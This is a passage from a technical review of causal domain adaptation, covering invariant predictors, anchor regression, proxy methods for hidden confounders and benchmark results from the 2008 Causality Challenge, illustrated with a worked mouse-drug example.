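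Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021), in *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, reduce the search by considering only subsets of Y's Markov blanket. They say that blankets in practice often have ten members or fewer, which leaves at most 1,024 subsets to test. When they ran Magliacane and colleagues' exhaustive search on 12 variables, it crashed after 72 hours without a result. Their own algorithm handled 100,000 features from a colorectal cancer dataset, with the patients' gender as the context variable. One version cut these to 80 features and reached 96.25% accuracy, slightly below the 96.87% of AdaBoost, a standard method that ignores causal structure.

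The algorithm also does not solve the hardest part of the original problem. C1 never varies within the source domain, so searching the source data cannot reveal whether C1 belongs to the blanket. Javidian and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using some labelled cases from the target domain or a method for missing data. In Example 2, the search would find the blanket {X1, X3}. Because this blanket contains no context variable, the algorithm would return all of it, which is the set the first drug makes unsafe.

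Zhou and colleagues show that the variety of the source domains can matter more than their number. They study linear models in which the misleading features are effects of Y, and the strength of these effects can differ between domains. If the strengths are the same everywhere, no amount of data is enough to identify which features to trust. Otherwise, under their conditions, the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between domains, so halving the difference quadruples the number of cases. In one simulation, raising their measure of diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 20% to 100%.

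They also find a trade-off between data and computing time. On simulated problems built to be difficult, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer cases than the best fast method to reach a given accuracy. Assuming that a related problem is computationally hard, they prove that in some cases exhaustive search needs only a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can succeed with the same amount.

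Fast methods can work when the problem has a helpful structure, such as when each misleading feature's correlation with Y changes visibly between domains. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest calculating how much each feature's correlation with Y varies between domains. For the mice, this check would miss the problem even if the source data included a drug that shifted X3, because adding a constant to X3 changes the predictions of a model that uses it but doesn't change X3's correlation with Y.

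The search method of Malarkkan and colleagues has a similar weakness. It uses a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, to propose feature sets that resemble the choices of several standard selection methods. It then favours sets whose error is low on average and varies little between environments. In tests on real datasets with distribution shifts, the chosen sets predicted better in new environments than those from several standard methods.

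However, the method fits a separate predictor in each environment before comparing the errors. If one environment contained mice whose X3 a drug had raised by t, the predictor for that environment could subtract 0.8t. With {X1, X3}, both environments would then have an error of 0.2, so their errors would not vary, even though a predictor fitted in one environment would fail in the other. Malarkkan and colleagues also use scores from invariant causal prediction to guide the search, and only those scores could steer the search away from X3 here.

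## Small shifts, worst cases and a few labelled examples

In the mouse example, leaving out X3 improves predictions only if the drug shifts X3 by more than about 1.12. With a weaker drug, a laboratory that insists on an invariant set loses accuracy to gain protection it doesn't need. The main theorem in favour of invariant predictors concerns the worst case, so its relevance depends on which cases the laboratory has to consider.

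### What the worst-case theorem proves

The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues is that, for an invariant set A, no predictor beats E(Y | A) in the worst case over target domains that preserve the relation between Y and A. For the mice, A is {X1}, and the rival is any predictor f(X1, X3) that also uses X3. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any target domain Q that the theorem covers.
2. Construct another domain, P, with the same joint distribution of X1 and Y and the same distribution of X3, but with X3 independent of both. The theorem covers P too, because Y still relates to X1 in the same way.
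3. In P, X3 is pure noise. At each value of X3 the rival is just some function of X1, and no function of X1 predicts Y better than E(Y | X1). The rival's risk in P is therefore at least as high as that of E(Y | X1).
4. E(Y | X1) ignores X3, so it has the same risk in P as in Q.

The rival predictor's worst-case risk can't be lower than the invariant predictor's, because for each domain there is another where the rival's risk is at least as high as the invariant predictor's risk in the first.

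This argument compares only the highest risk of each predictor, and those two risks may occur in different domains. The rival can still have the lower risk in every domain where X3 tracks Y. For example, if the drug shifts X3 by 0.5, the model with both features has a risk of 0.36 and the model with X1 alone has a risk of 1. The theorem doesn't establish which predictor has the lower risk under that drug or any other single drug.

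The argument also requires the class of interventions to include P. P need not look extreme, since X3 keeps its usual range and only loses its connection to Y. But if a laboratory knows that its drug only adds something to X3, that rules out P and the proof no longer applies. X1 alone is then still the best worst-case choice if the shift can be any size, but not if its size is limited.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, extend the result to hidden confounders. In an earlier variant of the mouse example, an unmeasured trait H affected both X1 and Y, with Y = X1 + H + N_Y, and no feature set separated C1 from Y. The causal function, here X1 itself, still has a constant risk, because its error is H + N_Y, whose variance is 2 whatever the drug does to X1. If an intervention sets X1 at random, any other function g(X1) has an error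 of H + N_Y plus X1 − g(X1). These two parts are independent, so the risk is 2 plus the mean square of X1 − g(X1). The causal function therefore has the lowest worst-case risk over all interventions on X1.

It is again a poor choice when the drug is weak. The best predictor in the untreated mice is 1.5·X1. If the drug raises X1 by a, that predictor's risk is 1.5 + a²/4, which stays below 2 until a reaches about 1.41.

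Christiansen and colleagues show that their framework also covers shifts in an effect of Y. Since X3 = X1 + N_Y + N_3, we can treat N_Y as a hidden cause that Y and X3 share, and the causal function is again X1. They prove that extrapolating beyond the range of the source data requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function.

### A smaller class can have a different winner

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, by Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), gives an example where the causes of Y are the wrong features even in the worst case. All the variables are binary. Y indicates whether an odd number of its ten causes are present, except that a hidden factor flips it 20% of the time. W is a noisy copy of the hidden factor, and Z equals Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. The target domain changes how common the causes are and makes W a fair coin toss.

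| Features | Error in the two source domains | Error in the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% and 4% | 49% |
| Causes | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% and 5% | 4% |

The classifier that does best in the first source domain fails because W has become pure noise, as X3 did in the proof. The causes are the only separating set, and their error is stable. Z isn't a separating set, because it sometimes copies W, but it equals Y at least 90% of the time whatever happens to W, so predicting Y from Z gives an error of at most 10%.

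This doesn't contradict the theorem. Predicting Y from only its causes gives the best worst-case performance over a class of domains that includes some where Z no longer responds to Y. Here the causal graph implies that Z responds to Y and W in the same way in every domain, which excludes those cases.

Jalaldoust and colleagues turn this kind of knowledge into an upper bound on a classifier's target risk. With one binary feature X and a binary outcome Y, every causal model in which X may affect Y is equivalent to one with two hidden variables. The first sets X to 0 or 1, and the second selects one of four rules for Y: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. The hidden variables may depend on each other, so eight probabilities describe the whole model. The method searches for the probabilities that maximize the classifier's risk while reproducing the source data and keeping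 every mechanism that the domains share. For larger problems, it represents the mechanisms with neural networks. A second procedure searches for the classifier with the lowest upper bound.

### Shifts of limited size

For the mice, we can work out the best predictor for a limited shift by hand. Suppose the laboratory knows that t lies between −τ and τ but has no idea how far the drug shifts X1. Consider predictors of the form

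X1 + w·(X3 − X1)

with a weight w between 0 and 1. X1 alone corresponds to w = 0 and the best model for untreated mice to w = 0.8. No shift of X1 can upset these predictors, because it moves X1, Y and X3 by the same amount, and so moves the prediction by that amount too.

X3 − X1 equals N_Y + N_3 + t, so the prediction error is

Y − X1 − w·(X3 − X1) = (1 − w)·N_Y − w·N_3 − w·t

and the risk is

(1 − w)² + 0.25w² + w²t² = 1 − 2w + (1.25 + t²)·w²

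The risk rises with t², so the worst case is a shift of τ in either direction. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero at t = τ gives

w = 1/(1.25 + τ²), with a worst-case risk of 1 − 1/(1.25 + τ²)

| Largest shift, τ | Best w | Its worst risk | Its risk if t = 0 | Worst risk with w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
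| 2 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 16.2 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | no limit |

The weight on X3 falls towards zero as τ grows but reaches it only when the shift is unbounded. For every finite τ, a predictor that gives X3 some weight has a lower worst-case risk than one that uses X1 alone, although the reduction is only 4% by τ = 5.

Feature selection misses these intermediate options because it either keeps X3 at its full weight or drops it. When τ is about 1.12, both choices have a worst-case risk of 1, while a weight of 0.4 has a worst-case risk of 0.6.

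In the source domain, the best weight on X3 is 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of N_3. Setting v to 0.25 + τ² gives the weight for a limited shift. The laboratory should therefore treat X3 as a noisier measurement of Y than it has been so far. Equivalently, it should minimize the source risk plus a penalty of τ²w², which is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients) applied to X3 only.

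### Anchor regression

A laboratory rarely knows which variables will shift or by how much. Anchor regression (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) takes the pattern of the shifts from the source data. It needs an "anchor", a variable that varies within the source data and that no other variable in the system affects, such as the batch in which the laboratory processed a sample.

The method splits each prediction error into the part that a linear regression on the anchor can predict and the remainder. It then minimizes

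mean square of the remainder + γ × mean square of the part that the anchor predicts

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. Larger values of γ penalize errors that differ systematically between batches.

Suppose the untreated mice came in two batches of equal size, A = 1 and A = −1, and that a difference in equipment made X3 = Y + δA + N_3. The predictor with weight w then has the error (1 − w)·N_Y − w·N_3 − w·δ·A. The anchor predicts only the last term, so anchor regression minimizes

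(1 − w)² + 0.25w² + γδ²w²

This is the worst-case risk from the previous derivation with τ² = γδ². If the batches shifted X3 by 0.5 in each direction, setting γ = 16 would protect the laboratory against drugs that shift X3 by up to 2.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this holds for linear models in general, including models with hidden confounders and feedback loops. With an anchor of 1 or −1, the penalized error equals the worst risk over shifts that follow the same pattern as the anchor's effect and are up to √γ times as large. An anchor that moves X1 and X3 together therefore protects only against drugs that move them in the same proportion as it does. If the batches differed only in X1, the penalty would not change the least-squares predictor, because its errors would already be the same in both batches. Anchor regression would give X3 a weight of 0.8 for every γ ≥ 1, and a drug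 that shifted X3 would increase the error as much as it would under least squares.

In their main example, a hidden variable H affects both the feature and the outcome:

X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise

H and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but least squares gives 5/3 because X also carries information about H. The anchor coefficient works out as (γ + 4)/(γ + 2), which is 9/7 for γ = 5 and approaches 1 as γ grows. If the target domain replaces A with a fixed shift t, a predictor bX has a risk of

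1 + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)²·(1 + t²)

| Shift in X | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

By the theorem, the anchor predictor with γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case risk for shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. It still has lower risk than the causal coefficient until the shift reaches about 3.46. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that exact invariance is too conservative when shifts are moderate, and write that "perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large".

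The causal coefficient can also be the wrong choice for large shifts if they affect something other than X. In the same equations, moving H by t adds (3 − b)²t² to the risk, which is 4t² for the causal coefficient and only 1.8t² for least squares. X rises with H, so a larger coefficient on X captures more of the change in Y. In a similar example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the causal coefficient does worse than least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift in H.

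All of these predictors depend on a limit that someone has to choose. If γ or τ is too small, the guarantee does not cover the drug, and if it is too large, the laboratory loses accuracy. Labelled cases from the target domain can replace some of this guesswork with evidence.

### An example with four features

Kostin and colleagues study how many labelled target cases this takes. They return to their example in which Y has two causes, X1 and X2, and two effects, X3 and X4. The intervention shifts every feature except X4, and each shift now has size t.

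| Features | Target risk | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3, X4 | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| X1, X2, X4 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1, X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 | 2 + t² | 3 | 11 |

The full set predicts Y by averaging three equally noisy estimates: X1 + X2, X3 and X4. Only X3 is off by t, so the prediction is off by t/3. The full set has the lowest risk until t reaches √1.5 (about 1.22), after which the largest separating set does better. The two causes alone do better than the full set only when t exceeds about 2.45.

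The last row shows the result of invariant causal prediction when the analyst has two source domains that differ only in X1. Every feature set that contains X1 passes the invariance test, and X1 is the only feature they all share. X1 is a parent of Y, but using it alone is worse than using all the features at every t, because a model without X2 cannot account for the shift in X2. Invariant risk minimization again gives the same predictor as least squares on all the features.

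Kostin and colleagues keep all eight sets that pass the test as candidates instead of taking their intersection. Two of them, {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4}, are also invariant in the target domain, and the risk of the other six grows with t². The source data are not enough to identify those two.

### How many labels it takes to choose

Kostin and colleagues prove that when two candidates' target risks differ by Δ, choosing the better one takes on the order of 1/Δ labelled target cases, and that no method can do it reliably with fewer.

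The lower bound comes from two target domains that are hard to tell apart. Both contain two equally common types of case. In one domain, Y averages √Δ for the first type and 0 for the second, and in the other domain these averages are swapped. In both, Y has noise of variance 1. Each domain has one candidate predictor that matches its averages exactly, and using the other raises the mean squared error by (√Δ)² = Δ. To tell which domain the data come from, the analyst must detect a difference of √Δ in an average. With n cases, the average has a standard error of roughly 1/√n, which is smaller than √Δ only when n is greater than 1/Δ.

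Kostin and colleagues show that if n is at most 1/(16Δ), any selection rule will, in at least one of the domains, pick the wrong candidate with a probability of at least 7/16, which is close to a coin toss. For Δ = 0.01, that covers samples of up to six cases. Blending the candidates doesn't avoid the problem, because a companion theorem shows that when n is below some constant divided by Δ, every learning algorithm has a fixed chance of losing at least Δ/8.

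Large shifts are therefore the easiest to detect. In the example with four features, the risks of the full set and the largest separating set differ by |t²/9 − 1/6|. At t = 5 the difference is 2.6. Near t = 1.22 it is almost zero, and no realistic sample would show which set is better. But a wrong choice increases the risk by only Δ, so it matters little when the choice is hard to make.

A large shift quickly reveals which candidates are unstable, but it does not help find the better of the two stable ones, {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4}, because their risks differ by 1/2 at any t.

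### The algorithm and its guard

The obvious method is to fit each candidate to the source data and keep the one with the lowest error on the labelled target cases. Its usual guarantee requires on the order of 1/Δ² cases, and it may also do worse than ignoring the source data altogether, a failure known as negative transfer. Kostin and colleagues propose a more careful procedure:

1. Fit a linear model to the source data for each candidate feature set, always including the full set. Split the labelled target cases into two halves.
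2. Using the first half, fit a model with all d features to the target cases alone. Keep only the candidates whose predictions are close to this model's, with a mean squared difference of at most a constant times d/n. If none qualifies, return the target-only model and stop.
3. Using the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with low error. Drop every candidate whose predictions are too far from the average, where the limit is now a constant times the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by n.
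4. Repeat the third step until it drops nothing, and return the average. If it would drop everything, return the candidate closest to the average.

The second step guards against negative transfer. A target-only regression typically has a risk about d/n above the best possible, so a candidate that makes similar predictions can't be much worse. If every candidate's predictions are far from those of the target-only model, the candidates are probably worse than it. The third step can use a tighter limit because averaging a short list of existing models requires less data than estimating d coefficients.

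With high probability, the result's target risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times d/n. If the source sample is large and the best candidate is close to optimal, the result also matches that candidate up to margins too small to detect. If the other candidates are also clearly worse, it matches the best one exactly. Because the first guarantee holds only up to a constant, the guard limits negative transfer, but the risk may still be somewhat higher than with target-only training.

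The theorem also requires a minimum number of labelled target cases, roughly proportional to d, however large Δ is. It relies on constants that the analyst doesn't know. In their experiments on physical and gene data, Kostin and colleagues set these constants by a rule of thumb that the theorem doesn't cover.

In simulations of the four-feature example, the algorithm had either four or eight labelled target cases. For small shifts, it did about as well as the full feature set. For large shifts, its typical risk fell to 1/2, even when it used no causal knowledge and the candidates were all 16 possible feature sets. With four cases and a medium shift, it did worse than the largest separating set, and the gap grew with the number of candidates. Eight cases removed much of this gap. Causal knowledge was therefore most useful at medium shifts, because it reduced the number of candidates.

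Sometimes knowing the whole causal graph doesn't shorten the list of candidate feature sets at all. Suppose Y causes all d features and the analyst knows that any of them may shift. The only separating set is the empty one. But if the intervention leaves some features alone and shifts the rest a long way, the best set is exactly the features it left alone. Any of the 2^d feature sets could therefore be the best one.

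### Relearning only what changed

Labels also let the laboratory adjust the weight on X3 instead of just keeping or dropping it. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues propose a way to do this when the invariant set is known. The laboratory can still learn P(Y | X1) from the many untreated mice, so only P(X3 | X1, Y) has to come from labelled treated mice. The method therefore treats X3 as missing for every untreated mouse, pools all the data and fits a joint normal distribution using the EM algorithm, which alternates between filling in the missing values and re-estimating the distribution. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer no guarantee for this method.

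The possible gain is easy to calculate if the laboratory knows that the drug only adds t to X3. With m labelled treated mice, it can estimate t by the average of X3 − Y, with an error variance of 0.25/m. Subtracting the estimate from X3 gives a risk of

0.2 + 0.64 × 0.25/m = 0.2 + 0.16/m

A single labelled mouse brings the risk to 0.36 for any t. That is lower than the risk of even the correct choice between {X1} and {X1, X3} whenever the shift is larger than 0.5. The laboratory could also estimate t from unlabelled mice, but it would need five times as many, because X3 − X1 has five times the variance of X3 − Y.

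## Unmeasured causes and the value of unstable predictors

Y's causes are safe predictors if the laboratory has measured all of them, or if the intervention does not change the unmeasured ones. In the mouse example, X1 was safe because the drug did not change N_Y, which stands for Y's unmeasured causes. A drug that changed one of those causes would change how X1 relates to Y.

### How an unmeasured cause breaks invariance

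Let X be the measured causes of Y and H the unmeasured ones. The distribution of Y given X is an average over the possible values h of H:

P(Y | X, C1) = Σ P(Y | X, H = h) × P(H = h | X, C1)

The first factor describes how the causes produce Y and is the same in both domains. The second gives the share of cases with each value of H, and an intervention can change it.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of smokers without a certain gene variant and 50% of smokers with it. If 20% of smokers in the source domain carry the variant, 18% of all smokers there get the disease. If 60% of smokers in the target domain carry it, 34% of smokers there get the disease. The causes act the same way in both domains, but a model trained in the source domain with smoking as its only predictor will underestimate smokers' risk in the target domain by 16 percentage points.

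*Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference in the Presence of Discrete Latent Variables* (Christiansen and Peters, 2018) gives a linear version, Y = X + H + noise. If the mean of H rises by δ, the average Y rises by δ at every value of X.

If H is unmeasured, no feature set can block the path C1 → H → Y, so the path acts like a direct arrow from C1 to Y. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues point out in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* that if H affects both X and Y, a shift in H fits neither covariate shift nor label shift (the assumption that P(X | Y) stays the same).

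Invariant causal prediction also loses its guarantee. Under faithfulness it still returns only direct or indirect causes of Y, but according to Christiansen and Peters it often returns nothing. They propose a weaker test for cases where the unmeasured cause H has only a few possible values. The distribution of Y given its measured causes is then a mixture of a few fixed distributions, and only their proportions differ between domains. The test can help identify causes, but predicting Y in a new domain still requires knowing the proportions there.

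### What a proxy adds

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study an example with one measured cause, X1, one unmeasured cause, H, and a third variable, W, that depends on both:

Y = H + X1 + N_Y
W = H − X1 + N_W

(In their notation, H, X1 and W are C1, C2 and X.) H, X1 and the noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. W is neither a cause nor an effect of Y, but it is a proxy for H, because W + X1 = H + N_W.

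In a source domain without shifts, the best prediction of Y from X1 alone is X1 itself. Its error is H + N_Y, so its risk is 2. A model with both features can use W + X1 as a noisy measurement of H. Half the variance of that sum comes from H, so the best estimate of H is (W + X1)/2 and the best prediction of Y is 1.5·X1 + 0.5·W. The error is then 0.5·H − 0.5·N_W + N_Y, and the risk is 1.5.

An intervention can raise the mean of a variable by δ or add independent noise of variance δ² to it. Both have the same effect on the risks:

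| The intervention acts on | {X1} | {X1, W} |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 1.5 |
| X1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| H | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + 0.25δ² |
| W | 2 | 1.5 + 0.25δ² |

If the mean of H rises, neither {X1} nor {X1, W} is invariant. The transfer bias is δ with X1 alone and δ/2 with W included, because W rises with H and captures half of the change. If the intervention instead acts on W, {X1} is a separating set, and including W makes predictions worse once δ exceeds about 1.41.

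Zuo and Wang's curves differ from these figures because they fit both models to 60 pooled training environments, most of which already contain a shift. Their fitted models therefore imply a higher mean for H and give W a weight of about 0.46. By their formula, W then becomes harmful when the added noise reaches δ ≈ 1.97.

A possible shift in H also changes the worst case. Suppose the laboratory knows only that the intervention moves the means of H and W by at most δ each. The highest possible risk is then 2 + δ² for X1 alone and 1.5 + δ² for the model with the proxy, the latter occurring when H and W move by δ in opposite directions. The proxy is therefore worth including for every δ, and X1 alone is safer only if W can shift further than H. This doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which requires an invariant set, because no such set exists here.

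### Choosing features from unlabelled target data

Since no feature set is best for every shift, Zuo and Wang choose one separately for each target domain. Their method needs labelled data from many source domains:

1. For each candidate feature set, fit one model to the pooled source data.
2. Summarize the features in each source domain without using Y, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
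3. Measure every model's error in every source domain, and learn a rule that picks a model from the summary with the lowest average error.
4. Compute the same summary from unlabelled target cases and apply the rule.

In the example, W normally has a standard deviation of 1.73 and a correlation of −0.58 with X1. Adding noise with δ = 3 to W doubles the standard deviation and weakens the correlation to −0.29, a sign that W has become less reliable. Adding the same noise to X1 also doubles the standard deviation of W, but it strengthens the correlation to −0.91, and W remains useful. Raising the mean of H changes neither the standard deviation of W nor its correlation with X1.

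Over test domains with these three kinds of shift, the method had an average squared error of 2.11, against 2.29 for always using W and 3.38 for never using it. It did equally well when the strongest training shifts were half as large as the strongest test shifts. With no shifts in training, it could not learn when to drop W and did no better than always using it. It did worse than always using W (2.80 against 2.49) when it had only five training environments per kind of shift and the training outcomes were very noisy.

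Zuo and Wang also tested a more flexible model, in which every coefficient can depend on the summary. It had a lower error in the main comparison, at 1.81, but selecting features worked better when there were five or more irrelevant features or when the test shifts were much stronger than the training shifts.

The first application to real data predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, treating each day as a domain. The method had a mean squared error of 33.78, 3.7% lower than the 35.08 of least squares on all four variables. The flexible model had a lower error still, at 30.37. Invariant causal prediction found no feature set that was stable across days, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.44. All four weather variables plausibly affect how many people cycle, so these results support adapting to each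 day but are weak evidence about non-causal proxies.

The second application was predicting income from census records, with each US state and Puerto Rico as a domain. The average error fell from 0.6165 with least squares to 0.6140, a tiny gain compared with the variation of about 0.02 between groups of held-out states. The flexible model's error was 0.6134 with a learned summary, but 1.18 with a simpler, fixed one. Most of that increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states.

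### Shifts that look the same

The method depends on different shifts changing the distribution of the features in different ways. If the intervention could add noise to either H or W, the variance of W would be 3 + δ² and the joint distribution of X1 and W would be the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only unlabelled data could tell the cases apart. A laboratory with the treated mice faced the same problem when the drug might have acted on either X3 or Y.

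With δ = 3, however, wrongly leaving W out increases the risk more than wrongly including it. Including W gives a risk of 3.75 in both cases, while leaving it out gives 2 if the noise is in W and 11 if it is in H. A laboratory that thinks the two cases equally likely should therefore include W.

Some methods avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the intervention acts only on the unmeasured cause. In the example, the average of W + X1 among unlabelled target cases then identifies the shift δ in the mean of H. Adding δ/2 to every prediction removes the transfer bias and brings the risk back to 1.5. But if the intervention shifted W instead, this correction doubles the bias and raises the risk to 1.5 + δ².

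*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best target predictor can be recovered under this assumption if the source data contain both a proxy and a "concept", a variable through which the features relate to Y. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) shows that several source domains can replace the concept. Its method looks for a "bridge function" of W and the features whose average over W, at each value of the features, equals the average Y in every source domain. With X1 as the only feature, the bridge function in the example is W + 2·X1. At a given X1, W averages δ − X1, so the bridge function averages X1 + δ, as does Y. The laboratory can therefore learn the function from labelled source data and average it over unlabelled target data, without estimating H.

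If H has k possible values, this requires at least k source domains that differ enough and a proxy with at least k values. If H is continuous, no finite number of source domains guarantees success. Tsai and colleagues construct a case where a bridge function fits every source domain but fails in a new one, although their method worked well in experiments with a continuous H and two source domains.

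A proxy may also fail to distinguish some values of H. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an expert who rates the quality of drone manufacturers but cannot tell some of them apart. They show that the best target predictor can still be identified if the source domains mix the distinguishable groups in sufficiently different proportions. Their proof also assumes that the differences in H that matter for Y show up between those groups, an assumption the analyst cannot test directly.

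When the laboratory has no proxy readings from the target domain, it can still use a proxy during training to protect against shifts of limited size. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, do this by using a noisy proxy in place of the anchor in anchor regression. The noise reduces the protection. If the hidden anchor has variance 1 and accounts for half the variance of its proxy, then with γ = 5 the guarantee covers shifts with a mean square of up to 3 instead of 5. The laboratory cannot tell from one proxy how noisy it is, so it would not know which limit applies. A second proxy with independent noise solves this, because the two are correlated only through the hidden anchor.

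### Do hidden confounders explain the success of ERM?

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, use hidden confounders to explain a finding from 16 real datasets, that models using every available variable predict better in new domains than models restricted to causes. Their theory concerns I(Y; Ŷ), the mutual information between the outcome and the prediction Ŷ. Let F be the features that the model computes from its inputs, and E the domain each case comes from. Then

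I(Y; Ŷ) = I(F; Y | E) − I(F; Y | Ŷ) + ½·[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | F)] + ½·[I(F; E) − I(F; E | Y)]

The first term is the information the features carry about Y within a domain, and the second is the part of the features' information about Y that the prediction loses. The brackets contain four measures of how much Y and the features differ between domains. The equation is exact for any causal graph, as long as the model computes Ŷ from F alone. The two brackets are always equal, because both equal I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | E).

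Reddy and colleagues then make a less secure claim, that both brackets are zero when a hidden confounder of X and Y shifts between domains and either X causes Y or Y causes X. They conclude that a model should learn relationships specific to each domain, and their slides for a 2026 conference present the result as a theorem. For the case where X causes Y, the proof uses open and blocked paths to argue that the first bracket is at least zero and the second at most zero. Since the brackets are equal, both would then have to be zero. But the graph cannot establish these inequalities, because d-separation identifies possible dependences without comparing their strengths.

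A counterexample shows that the claim is false in general. Suppose there are two equally common domains, and the hidden confounder U is 0 in one and 1 in the other. X equals U 90% of the time, and Y copies X half the time and U otherwise. Predicting that Y equals X is right 95% of the time, and this prediction carries 0.71 bits of information about Y. Within a domain, X carries only 0.19 bits about Y. Since the prediction is X itself, no information is lost, and the simplified formula gives 0.19 bits instead of 0.71.

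Reddy and colleagues prove that adding a variable that is informative about Y within domains increases the first term. They also claim that adding such a variable makes the relation between the features and Y more stable, but their proof of this relies on a rule that conditioning "usually" reduces mutual information. They consider domains that differ only in the hidden confounder. But if an intervention adds noise to W in Zuo and Wang's example, including W makes an invariant feature set non-invariant.

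### The simulation

Reddy and colleagues also simulate Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. One of their sets of equations shows how this can happen:

X = 0.3·U + noise
Y = X − 2·U + noise

The mean of U is −2 in one training domain and 2 in the other. From the first domain to the second, the mean of X rises by 1.2 and the mean of Y falls by 6.8. A regression on the pooled data therefore gives X a negative coefficient, although raising X by 1 raises Y by 1. In the main simulation, IRM and two other methods designed to generalize to new domains got the sign wrong, as ordinary regression did. Adding summary statistics of X for each domain corrected the sign, and adding a proxy for U improved predictions further.

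ERM using X alone is the model that fails in this simulation. The simulation can therefore explain why invariance-based methods need not beat ERM and why additional variables help, but not why ERM would do well without a good proxy.

The summary statistics also work only if the domains differ in U. If U varies little within a domain, the model learns to subtract about 6.7 times the domain's mean of X. In a new domain where an intervention raised X directly by 1, Y would rise by 1, but the model would predict that Y falls by about 5.7.

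### The evidence from real tables

Reddy and colleagues looked for hidden confounders in eight real datasets by estimating how P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) differed between domains. All four differed in every dataset, which they take as a sign of shifts in hidden confounders. But in the mouse example, which has no hidden confounder, the drug that acts on X1 and X3 also changes all four distributions.

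Some of the estimates are also impossible. For a dataset that records whether households received food stamps, the estimate of I(Y; E | X) is 2.1, but a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information. With X in place of F, the two brackets should be equal, but their estimates for this dataset are −2.09 and −0.02. GPT-4o, a language model, was also asked to suggest hidden confounders for each dataset. Its suggestions for food stamps, such as local economic conditions and state assistance policies, are plausible but do not show that these factors caused the differences in accuracy.

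Another test compared five prediction methods, and those with a larger difference between the first two terms of the equation tended to be more accurate. This only weakly supports the theory, because that difference is already part of the information the predictions carry about Y.

The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. The comparison used three nested sets of variables: clear causes, a larger set that adds plausible causes, and all variables. The methods were XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, a neural network, IRM, group DRO, which minimizes the error in the worst training domain, and VREx, which penalizes differences in error between domains. Their average accuracy in new domains was:

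| Method | Clear causes | Clear and plausible causes | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Adding the plausible causes improved every method's accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. We would expect this if the strict list left out some real causes, though proxies among the added variables could have the same effect. Adding the remaining variables helped XGBoost slightly and IRM by about 2 points, but made the other three methods less accurate. These averages therefore support including plausible causes much more strongly than adding every other variable.

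## What tests on real data have found

The 2008 Causality Challenge posed nearly the same problem as the one with the treated mice. *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) describes four tasks, each with a binary outcome. Entrants trained on data from a system that nobody had interfered with, then had to predict the outcome in one test set from the same distribution and in two where an outside agent had manipulated some variables.

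Guyon and colleagues use lung cancer to illustrate the problem. Smoking and coughing both predict the disease as long as nobody intervenes. Banning smoking may prevent the cancer, but cough medicine only stops the cough.

### How far the scores fell

Manipulation lowered the AUC of Chang and Lin's non-causal ranking on all four datasets, including REGED, which has 999 variables. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and the figures in brackets are the organisers' estimates of the best score reachable with causal knowledge.

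| Dataset | Variables | Training cases | Unmanipulated test set | First manipulated set | Second manipulated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGED | 999 | 500 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.956 (0.998) | 0.839 (0.954) |
| SIDO | 4,932 | 12,678 | 0.943 (0.947) | 0.752 (0.789) | 0.624 (0.767) |
| CINA | 132 | 16,033 | 0.972 (0.979) | 0.845 (0.898) | 0.816 (0.891) |
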